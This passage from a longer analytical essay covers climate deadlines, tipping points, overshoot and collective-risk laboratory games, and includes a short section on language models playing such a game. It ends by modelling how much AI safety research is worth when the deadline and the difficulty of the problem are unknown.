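Asayama and colleagues worry that governments facing an impossible deadline will extend it. Governments could redefine the limit to let warming pass 1.5 °C for a while and come back down. They could also turn to solar geoengineering, which reflects some sunlight away from the Earth. This could stop the warming quickly while CO2 kept building up. Asayama and colleagues compare it to borrowing time that only large-scale removal of CO2 can pay back. Without that removal, the geoengineering would have to continue indefinitely.

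They also fear what governments might do once an emergency is declared. People who declare an emergency seldom control what others do in its name, and a government could use the declaration to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule. Even a well-meaning government may focus on meeting a numerical target by a certain date and overlook whether its policies are fair or will last.

Their most general objection is that deadlines pass. If civilisation has not collapsed by 2030, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. Earlier climate deadlines have already passed. In 2006 the former American vice president Al Gore said that without drastic measures within ten years the world would reach a point of no return. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris negotiations for the United Nations, and several well-known colleagues listed what the world had to achieve by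 2020. The legal scholar Jesse Reynolds reviewed their list at the end of the three years in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*, published by Legal Planet. Electric cars were supposed to make up 15% of new sales, but their share in 2019 was 2.6%. Emissions did fall in 2020, but only because of the pandemic, and Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets for which data existed. He thought that missed deadlines make supporters despair and give opponents an argument to use against them, especially if campaigners respond by announcing a new date.

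Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and one of Asayama's co-authors, put the objection more strongly in a 2025 interview with Grist. He called 1.5 °C and 2 °C arbitrary numbers, chosen because they are round, and said that no scientific analysis shows a cliff edge at either. He dislikes the comparison of climate change to the asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*, because an asteroid either hits the planet or misses it, while the risk from climate change grows gradually. He prefers a comparison with the United Nations' development goals, which also have a target date of 2030, though nobody believes that fighting poverty will be pointless in 2031.

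Wagner and Samaras agree about the physics. They write that it will never be too late to cut emissions, and they quote the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who compared climate change to a slope we slide down rather than a cliff we fall off. Still, they think the 12-year deadline is right in practice. Cars on American roads are about 12 years old on average, one sold in 2020 could still be running in 2040, and some American coal plants from the 1950s are still producing electricity. Low emissions in 2035 or 2040 therefore require changing what people buy and build well before then. They think a date ten or twelve years away is close enough to focus minds and far enough off for large changes to take effect.

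This is a good argument for starting early and for setting dates, but it does not make 2030 special. Each year of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.02 °C of warming, and a country that halves its emissions in 2031 instead of 2030 has done only slightly worse. How people react to hearing about a deadline is still disputed, and researchers can test that.

### Do deadlines motivate people?

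Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse ran the most direct test, described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. They randomly divided more than 1,000 people into three groups. One read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing.

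People who read the deadline article thought climate change was more serious than the control group did, and they more strongly supported making it a government priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together. Those who read the refutation felt more able to help too, perhaps because it said that action at any time makes a difference, but they did not support political action more than the control group did. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign that the deadline made anyone give up.

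The result counts against the prediction of immediate despair. It is weaker evidence on whether a deadline works better than another alarming article would, since the control group read no article. It also cannot settle the worry about crying wolf, which can only be tested after 2030, because the study came out in 2021.

A much larger experiment suggests that a message's effect depends on what researchers measure. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), nearly 250 researchers compared climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). One was a "doom and gloom" message that did not focus particularly on deadlines. Members of the team reported in Scientific American that this message made people more willing to share information about climate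 change but had no effect on their support for climate policy. It also reduced the effort they put into a task that led to trees being planted. Having people write a letter to a member of a future generation about what they were doing for the climate today was more effective at increasing policy support.

The results of the two experiments are consistent if frightening people helps only when they also believe they can do something. Kohl and Stenhouse's deadline article raised that belief, and the doom message may have lowered it. This explanation is a guess, because the studies used different texts and measures.

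### A tonne avoided after 1.5 °C

Heat, storms and floods harm people whether or not the world has stayed under 1.5 °C. Someone who cared only about meeting that target would have no reason to save a tonne after the world had passed it, but that harm would continue. Broome's estimate of four hours of life per tonne does not depend on how much of the carbon budget is left.

A tonne of CO2 causes nearly the same warming above 1.5 °C as below it. Forster and colleagues use the same warming per tonne to calculate budgets for 1.6 °C, 1.7 °C and so on up to 2 °C. Each further tenth of a degree corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes of CO2, or a little over five years of emissions at the present rate. Avoiding a tonne becomes somewhat more valuable once the target is missed, because on Groom and Venmans's damage curve one more tonne does about 14% more harm each year at 1.6 °C than at 1.4 °C.

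Avoiding a tonne of CO2 emissions also avoids having to remove that tonne from the air later. Returning to 1.5 °C will require the world to remove more CO2 than it emits, which may work less well than preventing emissions. For small amounts, Forster and colleagues assume that removing CO2 undoes as much warming as emitting it caused. But in some models, removing CO2 after a large overshoot undoes less warming than emitting the same amount caused.

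### Tipping points

So far the slope looks smooth. The best reason to think climate change has real deadlines is that parts of the climate system may have a *tipping point*, a level of warming beyond which a change reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse. When the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, so it melts faster. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, which makes it prone to runaway retreat. Ritchie and colleagues compile the following estimates.

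| Part of the climate system | Tipping point, best estimate (range) | Time it takes to tip |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5) | 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre (deep mixing of seawater south of Iceland) | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0 °C (1.5–3.0) | 200 years |
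| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), which brings warm water north | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years |

These thresholds are levels of warming, so when the world reaches them depends on emissions. The world would reach 1.8 °C around 2041 at the present rate of warming, or around 2057 at half that rate. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025 Summary* (2025) warns that deforestation and warming together put the Amazon at risk below 2 °C, far below the best estimate of its threshold under warming alone.

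The ranges are so wide that the argument about Kagan's butcher applies again. Suppose that Greenland's tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.0 °C. Each tenth of a degree within that range then has about a 1 in 22 chance of crossing it, and a single tonne of CO2 has about a 1 in 5 trillion chance of helping to cause the loss of an ice sheet that holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres. Because many systems have uncertain thresholds, the expected harm rises fairly steadily with warming. The University of Exeter accordingly describes a risk that increases with every 0.1 °C and every year above 1.5 °C, rather than one that begins at a certain date.

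People also may not notice when they cross a threshold. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which can serve as a warning. But Ritchie and colleagues know of no comparable way to detect that a system has passed the point before it starts to change, so a government that waits for proof will probably act too late.

Permafrost, a supposed tipping element, behaves much more like a stock. Frozen Arctic ground can collapse abruptly in particular places, but Ritchie and colleagues conclude that permafrost as a whole probably has no single global threshold. Each increment of warming thaws a little more of it, and the damage depends on how much heat reaches the soil over time.

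### Going over the limit and coming back

Crossing a threshold doesn't always cause tipping. A large ice sheet responds so slowly that it may survive if the planet cools again soon enough, much as a frozen turkey can sit in a hot oven for a few minutes without cooking. Scientists call a temporary rise above a limit an *overshoot*. For a system of a given speed, the theory that Ritchie and colleagues use implies that the risk stays the same as long as

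(peak warming above the threshold)² × time above the threshold = constant

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of tipping if warming stays above its threshold for 100 years and peaks 0.1 °C above it. If the peak is 0.2 °C above the threshold, the time above it must fall to 25 years to keep the risk at 1%. At 0.3 °C, it must fall to about 11 years. The world therefore has a deadline for cooling back below the threshold, and the more it has emitted, the sooner that deadline comes.

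Norman Steinert, a lead author of the review, says in The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points* that keeping an overshoot short is arguably even more important than keeping its peak low. The formula, however, gives more weight to the peak, since halving the peak has the same effect as cutting the time to a quarter. Steinert adds that in practice the two go together, because a higher peak takes longer to reverse. The formula also has exceptions, since some systems, possibly including the AMOC, may tip because warming comes too fast, even if it never reaches their usual threshold.

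Ritchie and colleagues use the theory to estimate how many of the twelve systems they study would tip. If warming settles at 2 °C permanently, it is about as likely as not that five will tip. If it peaks at 2 °C and returns to 1.5 °C within a century, the number falls to three, and five or more becomes very unlikely.

The Greenland ice sheet could survive warming past its critical threshold if temperatures fell soon enough. Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, warmed two computer models of the ice sheet until 2100, cooled them at different speeds and simulated another 100,000 years. They put the threshold between 1.7 and 2.3 °C. The ice sheet survived in both models if the temperature was back at 1.5 °C or lower by 2200, however hot it had been in 2100. It also survived a peak of 6 °C or more if the world cooled to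 below 1.5 °C within a few centuries.

Greenland added more to sea level when temperatures took longer to fall. When they fell to about 0.5 °C above pre-industrial levels in less than 500 years, Greenland added at most around half a metre before the ice grew back. When cooling took a thousand years, it added up to 1.25 metres. When cooling took more than 5,000 years, the whole ice sheet could disappear, adding seven metres. In one of the models, ice that had gone completely did not always return, even when the temperature fell back below the threshold. Even if the ice sheet eventually recovered, people on the coast would have to live through the higher sea levels in the meantime.

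These results are from only two models, and other evidence is less reassuring. The review's best estimate of Greenland's threshold is 1.5 °C, lower than Bochow and colleagues' estimate, and some models suggest that a partial collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already be unavoidable. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that protecting the ice sheets requires bringing warming back to about 1 °C in the long run.

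Coral reefs have much less time. Heat can kill corals within weeks or months, and a reef that fails to recover for a decade or more counts as collapsed. The world has already warmed past 1.2 °C, the best estimate of the reefs' threshold. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 80% of warm-water reefs experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, in which corals lose the algae that feed them. According to Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, which accompanies the University of Exeter's report, reefs are more than 99% likely to tip even if warming stops at 1.5 °C.

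Yet the coral specialists who contributed to it write, "We're not saying everything is now lost." Reefs decline at different speeds, and some may survive in cooler refuges. Less fishing and pollution would help the others last longer. The specialists want warming to return below 1.2 °C quickly and eventually to 1 °C. Warming has already passed the threshold for reefs, but each bit of warming avoided still affects how many are left.

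Coral reefs are also where the date of an emissions cut matters most. Avoiding a tonne of CO2 in 2060 will help Greenland's ice about as much as avoiding one today, but it can't help a reef that collapses in 2040. The University of Exeter therefore calls for most of the cuts to come early, with greenhouse gas emissions falling to half their 2010 level by 2030. That is almost the same milestone as in 2018, and the world is far from meeting it. The Global Carbon Project expects CO2 from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026 but total CO2 emissions to rise slightly, to 43.3 billion tonnes.

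Returning safely from an overshoot also requires removing a lot of CO2. Ritchie and colleagues cite about 1.8 °C as the highest peak from which the world could realistically return to 1.5 °C by 2100, while current policies lead to about 2.6 °C. New methods of removing CO2, which exclude tree planting, remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. New and regrowing forests remove far more, but deforestation releases about twice as much as they take up.

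## Laboratory games with a target and a last round

Governments that want to stay under a warming limit must each pay for it, and they can see what the others pay. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) turned this problem into a game played for small sums of money in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. The game has a stock, because every payment stays in a common account, and a deadline, because nothing counts after the last round.

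Six students start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they privately choose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and then they see what everyone paid. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, they keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they lose all of that money with a probability they know from the start. An equal split of the target is €20 per player, which researchers call the fair share.

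Milinski and colleagues ran the game with ten groups at each of three risk levels.

| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | Groups that reached €120 | Average savings if everyone pays the fair share | Average savings if nobody pays anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a risk of 10%, a group does better by ignoring the target, so those failures are unsurprising. At 90%, every group had a strong reason to reach the target, but half still failed, mostly by a small margin. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because the players have contributed nearly the full amount and will probably lose the rest of their money as well.

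Groups in later experiments did better at the same 90% risk. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, repeated the game in Brussels without mentioning the climate, and about two-thirds of their 12 groups succeeded. In another rerun, in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, all the groups succeeded. The original 50% is therefore a poor guide to how often people cooperate in general.

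### The last payment

Suppose the risk is 90% and a player enters the last round with €22. The table shows what this player can expect to take home, depending on how much the account holds after the other five players make their last payments.

| The account without this player's last payment | Pays €0 | Pays €2 | Pays €4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €118 (just short) | €2.20 | €20 | €18 |
| €100 (far short) | €2.20 | €2.00 | €1.80 |
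| €120 or more (already safe) | €22 | €20 | €18 |

When the group is just short of the target, paying €2 raises the player's own expected savings by €17.80 and the whole group's by €107.80, from €12.20 to €120. When the group is far short, the same €2 achieves nothing, but it costs the player only 20 cents in expectation because they would probably have lost the money anyway. Once the account has reached the target, a player who pays another €2 loses the full €2.

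The players pay at the same moment, so nobody knows which row applies. If the only other possibility is that the group is already safe, paying €2 is worthwhile for a selfish player when the chance of being decisive is above about 10%. If the only other possibility is that the group is far short, a chance of about 1% is enough.

Cooperation is harder than this makes it look, because the decision in the last round depends on the previous nine. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove that the game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In one, the payments add up to exactly €120. In the other, nobody pays anything, and a single player who started paying would only lose money. The first kind exists only if the risk is at least 50%, while the second exists at any risk short of certainty.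 Unless everyone loses everything, players who paid less finish with more than players who paid more.

### When nobody knows the target

The climate has no agreed target like €120. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this matters by having 400 German students play in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell below a threshold. The players made non-binding proposals for a target and non-binding pledges, and then all bought their chips at the same time.

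When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when only the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups lost. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups pledged 158 chips on average but bought 77.

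The small return to each buyer explains the collapse. Once a group has 100 chips, one more has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the loss. That chance is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets a 5-cent return, so a chip that costs €1 is worth only 20 cents to the person buying it. It is worth €2 to the ten players together. An unknown threshold gives every contribution an expected value, as in Kagan's butcher example, but most of that value goes to other people.

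If the possible thresholds span only ten chips, one chip has a 1 in 10 chance of being decisive and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. In general, buying the last chips pays for a selfish player if

15 ÷ (width of the range) + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means a range of at most 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with five ranges, all centred on 150.

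| Possible thresholds | Groups that made themselves completely safe |
|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 |

The drop between the second and third rows occurs very close to where the formula predicts. Beyond the dividing line, though, most players still bought some of the cheap chips, which cost 10 cents and returned only 5 to the buyer, so they were not purely selfish.

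Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, added the unknown threshold to the ten-round game. Their 240 players in Western Australia had $40 each and would lose 90% of their remaining money if they missed the target. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and before round six some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

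| What the players knew about the target | Average paid per group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised payments, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise in the chance of success from 42% to 61% could be luck. The groups given the narrow warning could have eliminated the risk by paying $22 per person, but only two of the ten did. Most aimed for the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster.

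Uncertainty about the threshold did less harm here than in the poker-chip games, and Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that playing over several rounds may help. Part of the difference comes from the design, because every dollar raises the chance of success when the range of possible thresholds starts at $0, whereas the first 100 chips did not. But uncertainty also reduced contributions less, by about 15% in the Australian game compared with about half in the 2012 game.

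### Paying early, paying late and copying others

In the ten-round game, a euro paid in round one adds as much to the account as a euro paid in round ten. Timing matters only because paying early shows the others that someone is willing to pay, while waiting lets a player find out whether the money is needed.

In theory, waiting is the better strategy when everyone knows which round is last. In the simulations of *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players who held back early and made up for it later did better than players who paid the fair share in every round. Real people delay their payments much less. The Brussels groups paid about 12 units per round from the start, paid slightly less after round five and caught up in round ten.

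Early payments can also set a pattern that is hard to break. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players pay the maximum for three rounds and the other three pay nothing. When the players took over, those who had paid nothing kept paying much less than the others. Letting players announce their planned payments greatly improved the groups' chances of reaching the target, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference. In another experiment, by Milinski and colleagues, adding a second target halfway through the game led players to pay earlier and made groups modestly more likely to reach the final target.

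Fernández Domingos and colleagues made the deadline uncertain. The target stayed at 120 units and the game still lasted ten rounds on average, but for some groups it could end after any round from the eighth onward, with a one in three chance each time. For others it could end after any round from the sixth onward, with a one in five chance each time. The more uncertain the ending, the more people paid in the first five rounds. They also shared the cost less equally, with more players paying well above or below 20 units.

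Players in successful groups were more likely than those in failed groups to pay heavily in the first half, and this gap grew as the ending became more uncertain. Yet the groups with the most uncertain ending paid earliest and succeeded least often. Players in successful groups also tended to match what the others had just paid, while those in failed groups did so less or not at all. The experimenters did not assign anyone to pay early, so some groups may simply have had more cooperative members, who both paid early and reached the target.

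A model by Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, gives a more direct reason to hurry. In it, disaster can strike in any round, and each payment lowers the risk from then on. With two rounds, a player's expected savings are

(1 − αp(C₂)) × [(1 − αp(C₁)) × (W − c₁) − c₂]

W is the player's starting wealth, c₁ and c₂ are the player's payments in the two rounds, and α is the share of wealth that a disaster destroys. C₁ and C₂ are the totals that everyone has paid by each round, and p is the risk, which falls as the total rises. A payment in round one counts towards both totals, so it lowers the risk to the player's savings in both rounds, while a payment in round two lowers it only in the second. If disaster can strike only at the end, the factor with C₁ disappears, and a player loses nothing by waiting.

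Abou Chakra and colleagues simulated populations of about 100 players, mostly playing in pairs for up to four rounds, and let the more successful strategies spread. Strategies that waited did best only when the loss could come in a known last round and the risk fell steeply near a threshold. When the loss could come in every round or in one unknown round, strategies that acted quickly did best. The same logic applies when summing over possible deadlines for a safety problem. The behavior of human players in Brussels shifted in the direction the model predicts, although they only had to fill the account before the game stopped.

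### Language models in the same game

In October 2026 Huynh and colleagues published results for five language models in the 2008 game. They chose models that companies might run in large numbers. Six copies of the same model played together at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certain loss.

Human groups had paid more when the risk was higher, but four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every risk above zero. Four of the five paid even when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. Adding an instruction that only the player's own payoff mattered cut the zero-risk payments of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from about 20 units to less than two, so the payments depended heavily on the wording of the task.

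The models also made both of the mistakes in the table of last payments. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. They would have reached it in every game if each copy had repeated its ninth payment in the tenth round. Grok 4.20 kept paying long after the account was full. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost exactly the fair share and never failed when it played with copies of itself, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the copies, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pay slightly more than necessary, so its groups could reach the target even without Qwen3-235B's last payment.

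### Does cooperation get easier with time?

The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) uses simpler games to argue that time helps cooperation on climate change but will not help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. In each game, two players choose either to cooperate, by cutting pollution or developing AI carefully, or to defect. The table ranks the four outcomes for one player, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

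| This player's choice | Other cooperates, early on | Other cooperates, later | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Early on, defecting is better whatever the other player does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Later it becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best for anyone who trusts the other to do the same. According to the essay, this happens because overuse shrinks the gain from defecting, as when overfishing leaves too few fish for anyone to profit, because players meet again and can punish cheats, and because everyone can see the damage. In AI, by contrast, a lead doesn't wear out with use, the race may have only one round, and outsiders can hardly see a rival's progress or safety failures. The game would therefore remain a prisoner's dilemma.

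The experiments give the climate half of this argument only weak support. In *Carbon is forever* (Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni, 2018), people chose how much to pollute over many rounds. When pollution accumulated and went on doing damage, cooperation started high and then steadily declined as the stock grew, which is the opposite of what the essay predicts. *Climate Change* (Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari, 2017), which reports a related experiment, found that some people respond to emissions and others to the damage they have already suffered. By the time the second group responds, however, the warming that CO2 has caused is nearly permanent. The comparison with fishing is also loose, because burning cheap coal saves a country just as much money in a hotter world.

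The dividing line in the poker-chip game supports the essay better, because a larger loss widens the range of uncertainty over which cooperation pays. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the loss would have to be €95 per player, instead of €15, for cooperation to pay. Seeing the damage might therefore change people's behaviour if it convinced them that the stakes were several times higher than they had thought.

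There is better evidence that repeated play helps. The Brussels players gave generously when others had done so. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) found in simulations that being able to contribute over several rounds helped most when the risk was moderate. But the Australian groups that never learned more about the threshold contributed less and less over the rounds.

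The essay itself gives the best counterargument to its view of AI. Winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If evidence about failures, rather than accumulated damage, convinced developers of this, defecting would lose its appeal and the game would become a stag hunt. The essay also concedes that countries reached partial agreements on nuclear weapons despite similar incentives, though fear of retaliation and the ease of detecting tests helped. Its claim about a single round comes from the most pessimistic models of an AI race, in which whoever gets there first locks in the lead. If the lead can change hands, developers have several rounds to respond to one another, and the contrast with climate change is much smaller.

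### What the games leave out

Most of the players were students with a few tens of euros at stake, in groups so small that one person's €2 could plausibly decide the result. A traveller's share of the world's emissions is billions of times smaller than one player's share of a group of six. The games can show how people respond to a target, but not how a person should value a contribution that nobody will notice.

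The experimenters also made the risk depend only on whether a group reaches the target. A group that stops at €118 therefore faces the same risk as one that paid nothing, whereas the 1.5 °C limit is not a sharp threshold of this kind. The games end after the tenth round, so they can't be used to measure the value of a contribution made after the deadline.

The games leave out different features of AI safety. A player who holds back gains only the money they keep, while an AI developer may expect enormous gains from going ahead. Fernández Domingos and colleagues varied the date and kept the target fixed, and Barrett and Dannenberg varied the target in a game with no rounds. Safety researchers know neither the date nor the amount of work they need. The players also contribute money, which reaches the account at once. Someone who sees in round ten that the group is €2 short can still pay the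 difference, but a research group that discovers a gap a week before the deadline may need years to fill it.

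## Safety research when the date and the difficulty are unknown

Unlike the players in the ten-round game, who knew the target and could see how much was in the account after each round, a safety researcher can't see how much work is still missing and has only a rough idea of when the deadline will be. In the mid-2010s Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), worked out what an extra unit of research is worth to someone in this position. That value depends heavily on how much work everyone else will do before the deadline.

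### Logarithmic returns

If people do not know a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Suppose the difficulty lies somewhere between a and b researcher-years, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. If W is all the work that anyone does before the deadline, then

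chance of success = ln(W/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more researcher-year raises the chance by

1 ÷ (W × ln(b/a))

The range from a to b stays the same however much people work, so the value of the extra year is proportional to 1/W. For a problem that needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the formulas give:

| Total work by the deadline | Chance of success | Chance that one more researcher-year decides the outcome |
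|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researcher-years | 25% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 10,000 researcher-years | 50% | 1 in 92,000 |
| 100,000 researcher-years | 75% | 1 in 920,000 |

On the logarithmic curve, the nine-hundredth year of work is worth far less than the tenth, whereas the two were worth the same in the earlier example, where the difficulty was spread evenly from 0 to 1,000.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the exact range of difficulty matters little. If the hardest version of the problem needed 100 million researcher-years instead of one million, each extra researcher-year would lose only a third of its value. How much is at stake and how much work others have done are therefore usually more important when choosing between causes. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that nobody could solve soon, such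 as sending people to other stars.

The essay deals mainly with problems that have no deadline, where extra work makes the solution arrive sooner. Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. On these assumptions, an extra dollar of research yields roughly $22 of benefit. If that dollar comes a year late, people may wait slightly longer for fusion power, but they still get it.

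### AI soon or AI later

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report compares human-level AI arriving soon (within 20 years) with it arriving later (in 20 to 70 years), and leaves out longer timelines. Researchers in the 2040s could help prepare for AI that arrives in 2060 but not for AI that arrived in 2030. If AI comes soon, the people already working on safety will therefore have done a larger share of the total work, and each extra unit of their work is worth more.

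Write S for the soon case and L for the later one. The value of a unit of work aimed at S, relative to one aimed at L, is

[p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well aimed today's work is, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need the solution. The last ratio is upside down because an extra unit of work is worth 1/r.

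Researchers at FHI supplied the inputs. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without discussing them first. Cotton-Barratt thanked Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler and Carl Shulman, among others, for comments, conversation or estimates, but did not say who gave which number.

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
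| How well aimed today's work is for AI soon, relative to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline if AI comes later, relative to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done on the later problem, relative to the soon one | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The first model multiplies the first three medians:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

AI arriving soon was less than a quarter as likely as AI arriving later, but an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario.

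This model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. In fact a good paper may attract new researchers, who attract others in turn. Cotton-Barratt's second model takes this to the opposite extreme, so that all growth comes from earlier work. If people have done h units so far and the total grows at a rate g, it reaches h × e^(gt) after t years. One extra unit today grows along with the rest and becomes e^(gt) extra units by the deadline. Each of those is worth 1 divided by the total, so together they are worth

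e^(gt) ÷ (h × e^(gt)) = 1/h

The date of the deadline has dropped out. An early deadline leaves less time for the extra unit to multiply, but it also leaves a smaller total for the unit to be part of, and the two effects cancel. Only the amount of past work and the probabilities matter now, which gives

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

so work on AI later was worth about one and a half times as much as work on AI soon. Cotton-Barratt thought both models unrealistic and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

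The estimates behind the medians differ widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every input and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and suggested that people were probably doing too little to prepare for AI arriving soon. He suspected embarrassment was one cause, because preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

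### The first model with inputs for 2026

The 2015 inputs are out of date, partly because less than half of the original 20 years remains. The field has also grown from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). About 600 of them do technical research, and their number has grown by about 21% a year.

Suppose "soon" means 2030 and "later" means 2040. If the total work grows by a constant percentage each year, the resource ratio is the factor by which it grows in ten years. Growth of 21% a year makes the ratio 6.7. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports past growth of 10% to 25% a year for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Those two rates give ratios of 2.6 and 9.3. The table keeps the 2015 median of 1.5 for how well aimed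 the work is. Its probabilities are invented and assume AI arrives at one of the two dates.

| Chance that AI comes soon | Work grows 10% a year | Work grows 21% a year | Work grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 10 | 14 |
| 80% | 16 | 40 | 56 |

A figure above 1 favours safety work that assumes AI will arrive soon. Raising the growth rate from 10% to 25% multiplies the figure by 3.6, while raising the chance that AI arrives soon from 10% to 80% multiplies it by 36. The figure therefore depends mostly on the probabilities, and forecasters still disagree widely about them. In 2015 the FHI researchers disagreed most about the resource ratio, and their highest estimate was 21 times the lowest. Even so, someone who expects 21% growth should favour work that assumes AI will arrive soon unless they think the chance of that is below about 9%.

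The growth figures also suggest that the FHI researchers' median estimate of the resource ratio, 10, was probably too low. The middles of their two periods were 35 years apart, so a ratio of 10 implies growth of only about 7% a year. At 21% a year, the ratio would have been nearly 800, though no field can grow that fast for so long.

A reader of the growth analysis noticed that its author had repeatedly revised past numbers upwards, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. If the count misses the same proportion of people every year, the ratios in the table stay the same, but the absolute value of one person's work is lower. At 21% growth, the technical researchers on the list will have done about 9,000 researcher-years by 2030 and 60,000 by 2040. If the problem needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 80,000 chance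 of being decisive if the deadline is 2030, and 1 in 560,000 if it is 2040. If the true numbers are twice as high, those chances are half as large.

The comparison so far assumes that success is worth the same at either date. Forethought argues that it may not be, because a world that avoids an AI takeover could still fall under the control of a tiny group or suffer another catastrophe. Two of its researchers estimated that avoiding a takeover would be worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, though they said they might have reached a different conclusion on another day. That adjustment would lower most of the figures in the table by no more than a third, too little to reverse the answer in the lower two rows.

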